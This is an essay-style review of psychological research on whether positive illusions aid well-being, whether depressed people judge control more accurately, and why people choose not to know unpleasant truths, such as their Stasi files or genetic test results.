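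The last row comes closest to showing that illusions cause well-being. Of two people who start out equally well adjusted, one who is a standard deviation higher in self-enhancement ends up, on average, 0.14 standard deviations better adjusted. A habit of rating everything favourably is unlikely to explain this, because it should affect the earlier ratings too, but a promotion or a new relationship could, by first raising someone's opinion of herself and then continuing to make her happier. Dufner and colleagues also cite studies in which well-being came first and self-enhancement grew later, so the influence may run both ways.

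### Liked at first

The same meta-analysis tested the claim that self-enhancers put people off. Strangers formed a slightly better impression of self-enhancers than of other people, with a correlation of .11 across 22 studies. Among people who already knew them, the correlation was −.04 across 30 studies, too close to zero to show dislike.

Individual studies have found a steeper fall. On his blog, Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tabulates results from discussion groups studied by Delroy Paulhus. The correlation between members' self-enhancement and how well adjusted other members rated them fell from .36 early on to −.11 later, and in a second study from .35 to −.22.

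How others respond also seems to depend on which traits people overrate in themselves. Dufner and colleagues found that people who exaggerated their competence or dominance struck others as more competent and dominant (.21) but also as less warm and cooperative (−.10). The second figure shrank to −.02 in the three studies that used an outside benchmark, so others may have been reacting to narcissism more than to the false belief. On average, acquaintances don't reject self-enhancers, though Colvin et al. were right that self-enhancers' charm has limits.

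### A favourable self-view and an inflated one

Among people of equal ability, those with the highest opinion of themselves also overestimate themselves most. If they are happier, even a study with a perfect benchmark couldn't show whether the reason is that they think well of themselves or that they think better of themselves than they should. Researchers need to compare people of different abilities to separate the two explanations.

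Suppose we measure ability and self-rating on the same ten-point scale. Ana scores 7 and rates herself 7. Ben, Cara and Dev all score 4. Ben rates himself 7, Cara rates herself 4, and Dev rates himself 5.

| If what helps is… | …then the best off should be |
|---|---|
| a favourable self-view, true or not | Ana and Ben |
| overestimating oneself | Ben |
| accuracy | Ana and Cara |
| overestimating oneself slightly | Dev |

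The last row is the "optimal margin" hypothesis, which resembles Brunnermeier and Parker's prediction about optimism.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested these hypotheses against one another, along with two on which favourable or inflated self-views do harm. Across five studies with 2,823 people in total, they measured ability with tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Their method, response surface analysis, plots adjustment as the height of a surface over two axes, ability and self-rating. If only a favourable self-view matters, the surface rises with self-rating and stays level as ability changes. If overestimation matters, the surface also falls as ability rises, because a high scorer has less room to overestimate herself. If accuracy matters, the surface has a ridge where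 self-rating and ability match.

Humberg and colleagues found that a favourable self-view best predicted most of the six indicators of adjustment. They found a few effects of overestimation, but the evidence generally went against the hypotheses that people do best with an accurate self-view or with a slightly inflated one (the "optimal margin"). Taylor and colleagues had also looked for an optimal margin and found mostly linear relationships between self-enhancement and adjustment, with some levelling off among the strongest self-enhancers.

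The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) describes an analysis by He and Côté that tested five hypotheses about self-knowledge and adjustment. The data did not meet the conditions for any of them, though some patterns hinted at a benefit from overestimating oneself.

The result of Humberg and colleagues suggests that falsehood as such brings no benefit, but Ben could still lose something by learning the truth. Ana can have a high opinion of herself and be accurate, while Ben can't. If a favourable self-view causes people to fare better, he benefits from his mistake as much as Ana benefits from her correct belief, and he would lose that benefit if he came to see himself as Cara sees herself. But the finding could also arise because being content leads people to rate themselves highly, in which case Ben would have much less to lose.

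### Schimmack's objection, and a test with money

Schimmack thinks there may be no benefit to explain. In his view, the positive correlations arise mostly because both measures rely on people's ratings of themselves, and the studies in which someone else rates adjustment are too weak to establish a benefit. A study needs about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .12. Only two of the samples for which he lists a correlation with other people's ratings were that large. In one, with 602 people, a self-enhancement scale correlated at .26 with the participants' own reports of emotional stability but at .02 with their roommates' reports. In the other, with 900 people, the correlation with others' ratings of life satisfaction was .17 or .08, depending on how the researchers scored self-enhancement.

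Schimmack and Hyunji Kim also collected new data from 458 families, in which a student and both parents rated themselves and one another. They measured illusion by how favourably people rated themselves in general, and well-being by what all three raters agreed on. They found no significant relationship between the two. Replication Index's *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being* presents a second analysis of the same families, which put the effect of illusion on life satisfaction at .03. By its estimates, the habit of rating favourably accounts for about a quarter of the variation in self-reported life satisfaction and more than a third of the variation in self-reported good mood. A habit that strong could produce a correlation of .18 even if illusions had no effect.

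This is a serious problem for the first two rows of the table of Dufner and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show that illusions are useless. The margin of error around .03 runs from about −.05 to .11, so a small benefit could still exist. The outcome also depends on agreement between a student and her parents, so it leaves out any happiness she keeps to herself. A hedonist would count that happiness, and Schimmack concedes that his data can't rule it out.

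In *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* (2022), Kim, Lee and colleagues, including Schimmack, tried to measure positive illusion without asking people to rate themselves. They asked 338 students in Canada and South Korea to bet on whether they would succeed at each of ten tasks, such as solving riddles or spotting the differences between two pictures. A student who bet won a dollar for succeeding and lost a dollar for failing. If a student declined to bet, a coin flip decided whether they won or lost the dollar, so it made sense to bet whenever the chance of success was above one half. The researchers measured positive illusion as the share of a student's bets that lost.

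That share had no significant correlation with life satisfaction in any of the three cultural groups, or in either group in a smaller second study. The number of bets a student made correlated with life satisfaction in two of the five groups, at .26 and .33, but there was no similar correlation in the other three. The results in those two groups would fit the idea that confidence matters more than error.

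With groups of about 110 people or fewer, the researchers would have missed a true correlation of .18 at least half the time. Kim and colleagues also suggest that their method may have discouraged illusions, because the students had money at stake and, in the first study, saw part of each task before betting. Someone can be realistic about a riddle and still have an inflated view of his charm or prospects, which are closer to what Taylor and Brown had in mind.

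### Physical health

Some measures of physical health, such as blood pressure, don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they offer another way to avoid the problem of ratings. *Self-enhancement and physical health* (Sedikides, 2022) combined 87 studies of 22,415 people and found an average correlation of .01 between the two. Chen's recent review, *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, calls positive illusions essential for both physical and mental health, but the pooled evidence gives little support to so strong a claim about physical health.

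The correlation between self-enhancement and health varied with the measure. It was .09 when people rated their own health and .01 for symptoms such as pain and fatigue. For biomarkers, including blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol, it was −.13, meaning that self-enhancers were in slightly worse condition. We would expect this pattern if Schimmack's argument is right. The paper reporting it shares a co-author with the meta-analysis that found benefits for mental health.

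The biomarker result comes from 17 studies averaging only about 90 people each. Nearly half of all the studies used the same questionnaire, which may measure a wish to impress others more than a false belief about oneself. The six studies that asked people to compare themselves with others found a correlation of .18 with better health. Because 77 of the 87 studies measured everything at about the same time, they could easily have missed harm or benefit that takes decades to appear.

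### Holding an illusion and having one corrected

These researchers compared people who think highly of themselves with people who don't. None of them ran a trial in which they told people with flattering beliefs the truth. Cara has always known that she is a 4, and may have built a life that suits her. Ben would have to learn that he is a 4, perhaps after choosing a career on the assumption that he was a 7. Her happiness is a poor guide to how he would feel a month or ten years after finding out.

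He might be worse off than Cara for a time, because the news would disappoint and perhaps embarrass him. He might also drift back to his old opinion, as Taylor and Brown described, and suffer only a bad week. Or he might change course in time to avoid a failure.

The closest evidence comes from people whose everyday experience contradicted their illusions. In a study by Robins and Beer, which Taylor and colleagues summarise, people who overrated their own performance felt better in the short term. Over the longer term, their self-esteem fell and they withdrew from the tasks as it became clear they were doing worse than they had thought. But their poor results might have discouraged them even if they had expected to do badly.

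Most disclosures also concern a single fact, whereas self-enhancement is a general tendency. A man who overrates his intelligence, kindness and looks may learn that he failed an exam without changing his opinion of his kindness or looks. If the news lowered his overall self-enhancement by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the entire .14 association in the ten studies that followed people over time were causal, his adjustment would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for any of these studies to detect. News of a fatal gene could do him much more harm, but the harm would come from dread, regardless of what he thought of himself.

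## Whether depressed people see more accurately

Part of Taylor and Brown's case for illusions was that mildly depressed people seem to lack them. "Depressive realism" is the hypothesis that depressed people judge some things, especially their own control over events, more accurately than others do. The hypothesis comes mainly from four experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979.

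### A button and a green light

Alloy and Abramson tested a theory that people become depressed when they learn that their actions make no difference. If the theory was right, depressed students should underestimate their control. The researchers gave each student a button and a green light. On each round, the student chose whether to press the button and then saw whether the light came on. At the end, students rated their control over the light from 0 to 100.

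Her true control is the chance of the light when she presses minus its chance when she doesn't:

control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press).

Suppose she presses the button in 20 of 40 rounds. The light comes on in 15 of those 20 rounds and in 15 of the 20 rounds when she doesn't press. Her control is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the right answer is 0. If the light had come on in only 5 of the rounds when she didn't press, her control would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the right answer would have been 50.

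According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people who have no control over an outcome tend to rate their control higher when the outcome is frequent than when it is rare. If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a student presses a button, it will follow 15 of her 20 presses, compared with only 5 if it comes on 25% of the time. To see that she has no control in either case, she has to pay as much attention to the rounds in which she did nothing as to those in which she pressed.

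The depressed students' ratings of their control were close to the truth in all four experiments. The non-depressed students overestimated their control when a light they couldn't control came on often or brought them something they wanted, and underestimated it when they did have control but disliked the outcome. The theory had predicted that the depressed students would make the errors. Alloy and Abramson subtitled their paper "Sadder but wiser?", and people later repeated the phrase without the question mark.

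### Being right for the wrong reason

Someone who always gives low ratings of their control will be right when they have none. For example, a man who rates his control at half its true level will correctly say 0 when he has none, but will say 25 when the true figure is 50. *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, a study of patients with major depression, found roughly this pattern. The patients gave lower ratings throughout, underestimated the control they really had, and looked accurate only when they had none. Bujold, Henry and colleagues (2018), in *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs*, pooled 16 studies of 1,167 people and found that depressed people judged control more accurately on average, but that this depended on how much control they had. Low ratings can't explain everything, though, because Alloy and Abramson's depressed students also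 judged real control about right.

Another possibility is that depressed people press the button less. Two people might, for example, face the light that comes on 75% of the time whatever they do.

| What happens in 40 rounds | Presses 36 times | Presses 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Press, light on | 27 | 6 |
| Press, light off | 9 | 2 |
| No press, light on | 3 | 24 |
| No press, light off | 1 | 8 |

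The active person sees 27 apparent successes and has only four rounds to discover that the light comes on anyway, compared with the passive person's 32 rounds.

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo tested this explanation in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (2012), using flashes that a computer had scheduled in advance. Among 49 students, those with more symptoms of depression gave lower ratings of control (a standardised coefficient of −.27, just short of statistical significance) and pressed less often (−.52). After the researchers adjusted for how often people pressed, symptoms had almost no relationship with ratings (−.06). In a second study, they randomly assigned 198 internet users to be told either to press often or to press on half the rounds. Symptoms then predicted neither pressing nor ratings, as the passivity account implies.

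The second study is weaker support than it looks. No participants were free to press as they liked, so we can't tell whether depressive realism would have appeared in that sample anyway. Telling participants to press often raised their average rating only from 26.1 to 30.5, a gap that chance could easily produce. People who pressed more did give higher ratings, but perhaps they pressed more because they already felt in control.

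Another possible explanation is the length of the pauses between rounds. *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgements* (Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) found that depressed and non-depressed people differed only when the experiment included long stretches in which nothing happened. *Depressive realism and the effect of intertrial interval* (Msetfi, Murphy and Simpson, 2007) found that longer pauses made non-depressed students think they had more control.

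*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains why that might be reasonable. During a pause, nobody presses and no light appears. If a student counts the pauses as 40 more moments without a press, she has seen the light in 15 of 60 such moments, or 25%, compared with 75% of the moments when she pressed. By that count, her control is 0.5, and the non-depressed students who claimed some control were right. One could object that the button doesn't work during a pause, so the pauses give no evidence about what pressing does. But even if the depressed students gave the right answer, Msetfi and colleagues think it was because they were worse at taking in the background, not because they were better at judging control.

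### How large the effect is

A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Moore and David Fresco, covering 75 studies and 7,305 participants, found an overall effect in favour of depressive realism of 0.07 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52 times in 100. Both groups were too positive on average, by 0.14 standard deviations among the depressed and 0.29 among the non-depressed.

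The effect was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard for checking people's answers and 0.03 in studies that had one. The smaller figure is the better guide, because a gloomier answer isn't always more accurate.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the light experiment with 246 online workers and 134 students, after registering their plans. Participants played 40 rounds in one of three conditions, as described in Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. In two conditions they had no control over the light, which came on a quarter of the time in one and three-quarters of the time in the other. In the third they had some control. The researchers added to the original design by asking for ratings of control during the task as well as at the end, measuring anxiety, and having people estimate their own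 scores on an intelligence test to check for overconfidence.

Dev and colleagues found no evidence that symptoms of depression were related to illusions of control or overconfidence. According to Neuroscience News, people in the online group who had more symptoms overestimated their control more, possibly because they were also more anxious.

A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings. The second is close to the version people usually retell, but the study did not test the other three. It was also too small to rule out a very weak effect. It would have needed about 6,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. The study does still count against the idea that depressed people are noticeably wiser.

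Other individual studies have produced conflicting results. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people who had no control rated their control at 14.9 on average if they had few symptoms of depression and at 1.2 if they had more. This difference only just reached statistical significance. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found no such difference, even when the researchers encouraged depressed participants to ruminate.

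The largest analysis so far, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), pooled 151 samples totalling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. Realism was more likely in tasks that involved judging control, thinking about oneself or working through something complicated. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression and when people had to interpret ambiguous social situations. So the light experiments may have found a real effect in one kind of task. But distortion was also more common in papers that didn't mention depressive realism, which suggests that researchers' expectations may have influenced the tasks they chose or the results they published.

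### Good news and bad news

Psychologists have also studied how depressed people respond to being told the facts, which is closer to what happens in a disclosure. In the usual task, a participant estimates her chance of suffering a misfortune such as card fraud. She then sees the average chance for people like her and estimates her own again. Healthy people tend to revise their estimates more after good news, when the average is lower than their estimate, than after bad news, but depressed people seem not to. *Losing the rose tinted glasses* reported this difference between 15 depressed and 14 healthy people and described the depressed group's revisions as unbiased.

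*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) reports the first independent replication, with 54 depressed and 56 healthy people. The healthy group moved their estimates by 12.5 percentage points after good news about the risk of misfortunes and by 8.0 after bad news. The depressed group moved theirs by 10.5 and 11.3. However, the groups started with errors of different sizes, and people whose estimates are further from the truth have further to move. The lower half of this table adjusts for that difference.

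| | Healthy | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate: misfortunes | 36% | 45% |
| First estimate: pleasant events | 41% | 33% |
| Movement after good news about misfortunes, as a share of the error | 52% | 38% |
| Movement after bad news about misfortunes, as a share of the error | 36% | 54% |

On this measure the depressed group weren't unbiased at all. They favoured bad news about as strongly as the healthy group favoured good news.

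The depressed group's first estimates weren't consistently more realistic either. The errors that Hobbs and colleagues report imply that the true averages were about 31% for the misfortunes and 24% for the pleasant events. The depressed group came closer on pleasant events and the healthy group came closer on misfortunes.

Some psychologists doubt that the task measures bias. *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) found no evidence of bias in five experiments and used simulations to argue that the method is unsound. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that 40% of people get a disease but puts her own risk at 20%. She then learns that the true average is 30%. Researchers using the task count this as bad news, because 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk, and they expect her to raise that estimate. But the disease is rarer than she thought,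 so she should lower it, to about 14% if she keeps the same odds relative to the average. The researchers would then conclude that she had ignored bad news.

Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the bias survives three robustness tests and appears for pleasant events as well as misfortunes. Hobbs and colleagues' results look very different depending on how the updates are scored. After news about pleasant events, their healthy group revised their estimates by 7.8 points whether the news was good or bad, which looks unbiased. But as a share of their initial error, they revised by 58% after good news and 30% after bad, which looks very optimistic. The depressed group showed similar optimism on that measure.

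If hope causes the asymmetry, it should vanish for events that nobody hopes for or fears. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found an apparent bias for such neutral events in three preregistered studies totalling 300 people. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, attributed this result to changes that Burton and colleagues had made to the task. They pointed out that three other ways of analysing the same data showed no bias. They also found none in a study of 100 new participants, which wasn't preregistered, using events such as buying laundry detergent. Each side has mostly confirmed its own position, and the dispute remains open.

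Even if the bias is genuine, depressed people who lack it aren't necessarily accurate, because being slow to accept good news is also an error. *Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, a meta-analysis of 33 papers covering 3,431 people, found that people with more symptoms revised their beliefs slightly less after good news (a correlation of −.11). It found no link between symptoms and how much people revised their beliefs after bad news.

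A more direct test is to compare people's predictions with what later happens to them, since a depressed person may really face worse odds than average. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Joe Maffly-Kipp and colleagues asked 372 adults to predict 40 everyday events, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, over the coming month. They later asked which events had happened. People with few depressive symptoms expected more good events than they got, and people with many symptoms expected fewer. People with more symptoms were also less accurate about bad events. The study relied on participants' memories, but if depressed people forget good events, that would have made their pessimism look smaller than it was.

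### Which way the influence runs

If depressed people don't see more clearly, Taylor and Brown lose one of their arguments, but illusions could still protect people. Cheerful and depressed people might both be mistaken, and their rosy or gloomy mistakes might keep them that way.

Even a solid finding of depressive realism would not have shown that the truth depresses people. Alloy and Abramson's students were already depressed or not before they began the button task. Low mood might have sharpened the depressed students' judgement, or they might have been more passive, which improved their ratings by accident. Blanco and colleagues write that the illusion of control protects against stress, citing a 1992 study by Alloy and Caroline Clements. But that study has the same weakness, because its students already differed in how prone they were to the illusion.

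One experiment, *Negative Mood and Optimism Bias* (2024), put some students in a sad mood and others in a neutral one before the updating task. Only the neutral group favoured good news. If the task is sound, sadness can make people less optimistic, at least during a laboratory session. Testing whether accuracy makes people sad would require a disclosure trial.

For many depressed people, the truth would be good news, because more pleasant things will happen to them than they expect. The news might not cheer them for long. In Maffly-Kipp's study, according to Dolan, people with many symptoms readily raised their expectations after something good happened, but by the third month they had often lowered them again.

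## How often people choose not to know, and why

Many people act as though knowing certain truths would make them worse off. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, in *Homo Ignorans* (2016), call this deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use information. Researchers usually add two conditions: the information takes little or no money or effort to get, and the person has a stake in it. Someone who ignores classic car auction results because cars bore her isn't deliberately ignorant, and neither is a patient whose doctor hides a diagnosis from her.

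### What people gain by not knowing

Hertwig and Engel describe several functions of deliberate ignorance. The most familiar is avoiding distress or regret. When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced in 2007, he asked not to be told whether he had the APOE variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance* explains that the result would have been little use to him because there was no effective treatment. A bad result would probably have weighed on him.

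People also stay ignorant to preserve suspense, as when expectant parents ask not to be told their baby's sex. Others choose ignorance to be fair. Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and orchestras audition players behind a curtain. Ignorance may also protect motivation, much as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-confidence. Someone about to open a restaurant might not want to know how many new restaurants close within a year. Ignorance can also save attention, one reason people give for avoiding the news.

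People can also stay ignorant as a strategy, often to the detriment of others. A pedestrian who stares at his phone forces everyone else to get out of his way. A manager who never asks how his staff win contracts can later deny responsibility. In an experiment by the economist Jason Dana and colleagues, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, most took the $5. In another version, the $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the stranger than the $5 option, and participants could find out which for free. Many took the $6 without finding out.

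Watson avoided a fact about himself, while these participants avoided guilt about someone else's loss. Some choices involve both a fact about oneself and possible harm to someone else. A man who avoids his HIV test result spares himself fear, but he may infect his partner.

### How many people decline

*Cassandra's Regret*, by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, reports in-person interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population on age, sex, region and size of town. Interviewers asked whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. The table gives the German results. Where the figures don't add up to 100%, the remaining respondents were uncertain or, for the baby's sex, would leave the decision to their partner.

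| Would you want to know… | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% | 4.5% |
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% | 6.3% |
| as a newlywed, whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| the result of a World Cup match while you watch a recording? | 76.9% | 23.1% |
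| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 6.8% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| the sex of your unborn child? | 40.3% | 43.4% |

The Spanish results were similar overall, though Spaniards were more keen to be surprised at Christmas and less keen to be surprised by a baby's sex.

Many of these refusals are hard to explain if information matters only for decisions. A woman who knew when her husband would die could plan their savings and decide how to spend their remaining time. But Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked questions whose answers people seemed likely not to want, so the figures don't show how often people refuse information in general. The sapphire question doesn't fit the usual definition, because the test would cost €50 and the buyer couldn't return the stone. Also, no real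 test can predict death with the certainty described in the questions.

The share of people who choose not to know varies more when the questions are more varied. In *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance*, Hertwig, Woike and Schupp (2021) asked 1,910 German residents aged 21 to 99 about 13 scenarios. About 90% didn't want to know the exact date of their death, but only about 21% didn't want to know whether an antique statue they had bought was authentic. The median share who didn't want to know was 51% across the scenarios.

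Turning down a hypothetical offer of information has no consequences, so it is useful to study choices about real information. Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020) cite several examples in *Measuring Information Preferences*. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors were less likely to log on to their accounts on days when the market was down. Many of them probably knew that prices had fallen, so they may have been avoiding the sight of their own losses. Ganguly and Tasoff found that participants in a laboratory experiment would give up part of their earnings to avoid learning the result of a test for a sexually transmitted disease, and more so when the disease was more severe. This fits Kőszegi's model, which predicts that anxiety makes people avoid information mainly when the news might be very bad. In an experiment by Eil and Rao, many people who had learned that others rated them as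 less attractive than some fellow participants would pay not to learn their exact rank.

These experiments are more convincing than studies that count missed appointments, because someone who can't be bothered to collect a result won't pay to avoid it. Offering people money to collect a result also helps to separate reluctance to know from laziness. In Malawi, according to Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, about 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results even when researchers offered them money.

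### The same person, a different subject

Ho and colleagues wrote a 13-item questionnaire to find out whether some people are temperamentally inclined to avoid information. Eleven of the items describe a situation in which a person could learn something useful but perhaps unpleasant about money, health or how others see them. Among 380 online workers, 51% didn't want to know how much they would have saved for retirement had they picked a different fund, and 44% didn't want an estimate of their life expectancy. Only 21% didn't want to know whether they had a high risk of Alzheimer's. On average, people turned down the information about a third of the time.

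The 44% is half the share of Germans who didn't want to know when they would die. This may be because an estimate leaves more room for hope than a date does, but the two samples also differed in many other ways.

People's answers were fairly stable. When 499 people answered the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated at .64. But a person who avoids one kind of news may welcome another. People's preferences about health and money correlated at .39 after adjusting for measurement error, so their preferences about health news would account for only about 15% (.39 squared) of the differences in their preferences about financial news.

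Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero found a similar pattern. Germans who didn't want to know when they would die usually didn't want to know the cause either (a correlation of .83), but the correlation between wanting to know the time of their death and wanting to know about divorce was only .28. The average correlation among the more pleasant questions was .14, so whether someone wants to know football results barely helps predict whether she wants to know her baby's sex. Hardly anyone gave the same answer to every question. About 1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know the answers to all ten. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, 1.2% always wanted to know and 2.8% never did.

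The preference for not knowing also differs with age. Hertwig and colleagues found that people over 50 were more likely than people in their twenties to prefer ignorance, and that people over 70 differed most from the young on genetic tests and incurable disease. The researchers suggest that older people protect their mood more carefully. The study compared age groups at a single point in time, so the difference could also be between generations. Ho and colleagues found no effect of age, but the average age of their first sample was only 35.

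In a further study, Ho and colleagues tested whether their questionnaire predicted real choices. They offered 1,459 people links to websites on topics such as their risk of burnout, the gender pay gap in their occupation, and the local effects of climate change. People who scored as more eager for information were more likely to accept, even when they had filled in the questionnaire two weeks earlier. An older questionnaire, in which people agree or disagree with general statements such as "I would rather not know how others perceive me", didn't predict their choices. It seems better to ask people about a specific case than about their general attitude to the truth.

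Even so, declining a link is weak evidence of fear, because online workers may have been busy or uninterested. In the first round of the study, 74% declined the link about burnout, and 50% did in the second round two weeks later. Participants were randomly assigned which offer they got in each round, so the gap suggests that many refusals depended more on circumstances than on a stable preference not to know.

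### The files of the East German secret police

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 200,000 informants. After reunification, a 1991 law allowed people to apply to see their Stasi files. Joachim Gauck, the first head of the archive, argued that every victim should have this right. A later head, Roland Jahn, learned from his own file that his lawyer had been an informant, and said that knowing this helped him recover the life the Stasi had stolen from him.

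*Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports that nearly 2.17 million people had applied by the end of 2020 to see the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, might have kept on them. For about two in five of them, the archive found nothing. To estimate how many people stayed away, researchers surveyed 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, only 277 (28%) had applied to see it. If everyone who suspected there was a file had applied, the archive would have received roughly 5.25 million applications.

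Some of the other 72% may never have got round to it. To find out why people hadn't asked for their files, Hertwig and Ellerbrock recruited volunteers who believed they had one but hadn't requested it. They gave 134 of them a list of 15 reasons, and people chose about five each. The table shows ten of the 15.

| Reason for not reading the file | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant to my life | 78.4% |
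| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| I might find it harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| Applying takes too much paperwork | 40.3% |
| The file would tell me nothing new | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to view East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
| The file may not be accurate | 29.1% |
| I know people who regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |
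| It would remind me of shameful things I did | 8.2% |

The most common reason people gave, that the information was irrelevant, is misleading. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also worried that someone close to them had been an informant. Longer interviews with 22 other volunteers made this clearer. One man said that knowing who had informed on him couldn't change the past, but also that it could haunt him for life and destroy friendships. Another blamed the paperwork, though he had filled in the forms more than once without sending them. He suspected his former partner, and he went on to say that he didn't want to read who had betrayed him.

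Other interviewees' reasons had little to do with their feelings about what they might find. One refused to "ask permission" from the new German state to see a file he regarded as his own. A former official of the ruling party didn't want to join what he considered a witch hunt against informants.

These people volunteered after hearing about the research in the media, and a third of the 134 had belonged to the ruling party, so their reasons may not be typical. None of the interviewees reported severe persecution, such as imprisonment. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who suffered it may feel a stronger need to know who was responsible.

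We also don't know whether people who avoided their Stasi files would have been worse off for reading them. A spokeswoman for the archive, quoted in DW's *East Germans shy away from Stasi archives*, believed that most people who had seen their files were grateful for the chance. But those people had chosen to look, and may have been better able to bear what they found than people who chose not to.

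### Two models of the choice

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain refusals by anticipated regret. In their model, people imagine the worst regret each option could bring and choose the option whose worst regret is smaller. Suppose a 50-year-old would lose 50 points of happiness by learning that she will die early and gain 20 by learning that she will live long. The most she could regret is 50 points if she finds out and 20 if she doesn't, so she declines to find out.

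The rule ignores probability, unlike economists' models of dread. The woman would decline whether the chance of an early death was one in two or one in a thousand. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero intend the rule for cases where people can't easily estimate the odds, and the Stasi interviews fit it fairly well. In nearly 1,000 pages of transcripts, Hertwig and Ellerbrock found nobody who put a number on the chance of a betrayal.

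Other evidence for the regret model is weak. The model predicts that cautious people, who would take a sure €40 over an even chance of €100, should also be more inclined to avoid information. They were more likely to avoid it on all ten questions, but by an average of only 4 percentage points. Hertwig and colleagues instead asked people how willing they were to take risks, and found that the answers didn't predict who would choose not to know.

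Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose a broader model. They suggest that people estimate how information will affect what they do, how they feel and how well they understand the world, and combine these estimates into a single value. A simple way to write this is

value = *a* × usefulness + *b* × feeling + *c* × understanding,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights that a particular person gives to each. Someone looks if the total is positive and avoids the information if it is negative.

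Two former East Germans could agree about what their files are likely to contain and how much reading them would hurt, yet choose differently because one cares more about understanding. Suppose both expect their files to score 1 for usefulness, −6 for feeling and 4 for understanding. The first gives each score a weight of 1, gets a total of −1 and doesn't apply. The second gives understanding a weight of 2, gets 1 − 6 + 8 = 3 and applies.

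The model can also explain why people read about things that they can't change and that don't cheer them up. Its weakness is that, with the right weights, it could fit almost any choice after the fact. It is more informative when researchers measure its three parts separately. Neuroscience News' *Whether People Inform Themselves or Remain Ignorant Is Due to Three Factors* reports that a later study co-led by Sharot found that most people prioritized one of the three parts. Some mainly considered their feelings, some mainly considered usefulness, and others mostly sought information about things they often thought about.

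In *Would You Want to Know?*, a short account of their theory, Sharot and Sunstein say that people sometimes seek too much information and sometimes too little. One possible reason is that every term in the sum is a prediction, and people may predict badly.

### Do avoiders know how they would feel?

Psychologists who study affective forecasting have found that people can usually predict whether news will make them feel good or bad, but tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. This error is called the impact bias. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, junior professors predicted that being refused tenure (a permanent post) would make them unhappy for several years. But people whom the same university had already refused were about as happy as those who had got tenure.

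Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson offer two main explanations for this error. When people imagine a bad event, they focus on it and forget that work, friends and meals will still take up most of their day. They also underestimate how well they can explain a disappointment to themselves and find something to like in the result. Some psychologists think the studies exaggerate the error, because people may predict how they will feel about losing the job but are later asked how they feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson have defended their finding.

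If people who avoid information make this mistake, some of them would be better off finding out. How many depends on more than the size of the error, because people also overestimate how long good news will please them. Suppose Lisa, who has even odds of carrying the Huntington's gene, expects to lose 60 points from a bad result and gain 30 from a good one, and thinks knowing either way would be worth 5 points for planning her life. She expects to lose 10 points on average by taking the test (0.5 × −60 + 0.5 × 30 + 5), so she declines. If both feelings were only a quarter as strong as she expects, she would gain 1.25 points on average, and declining would be a mistake.

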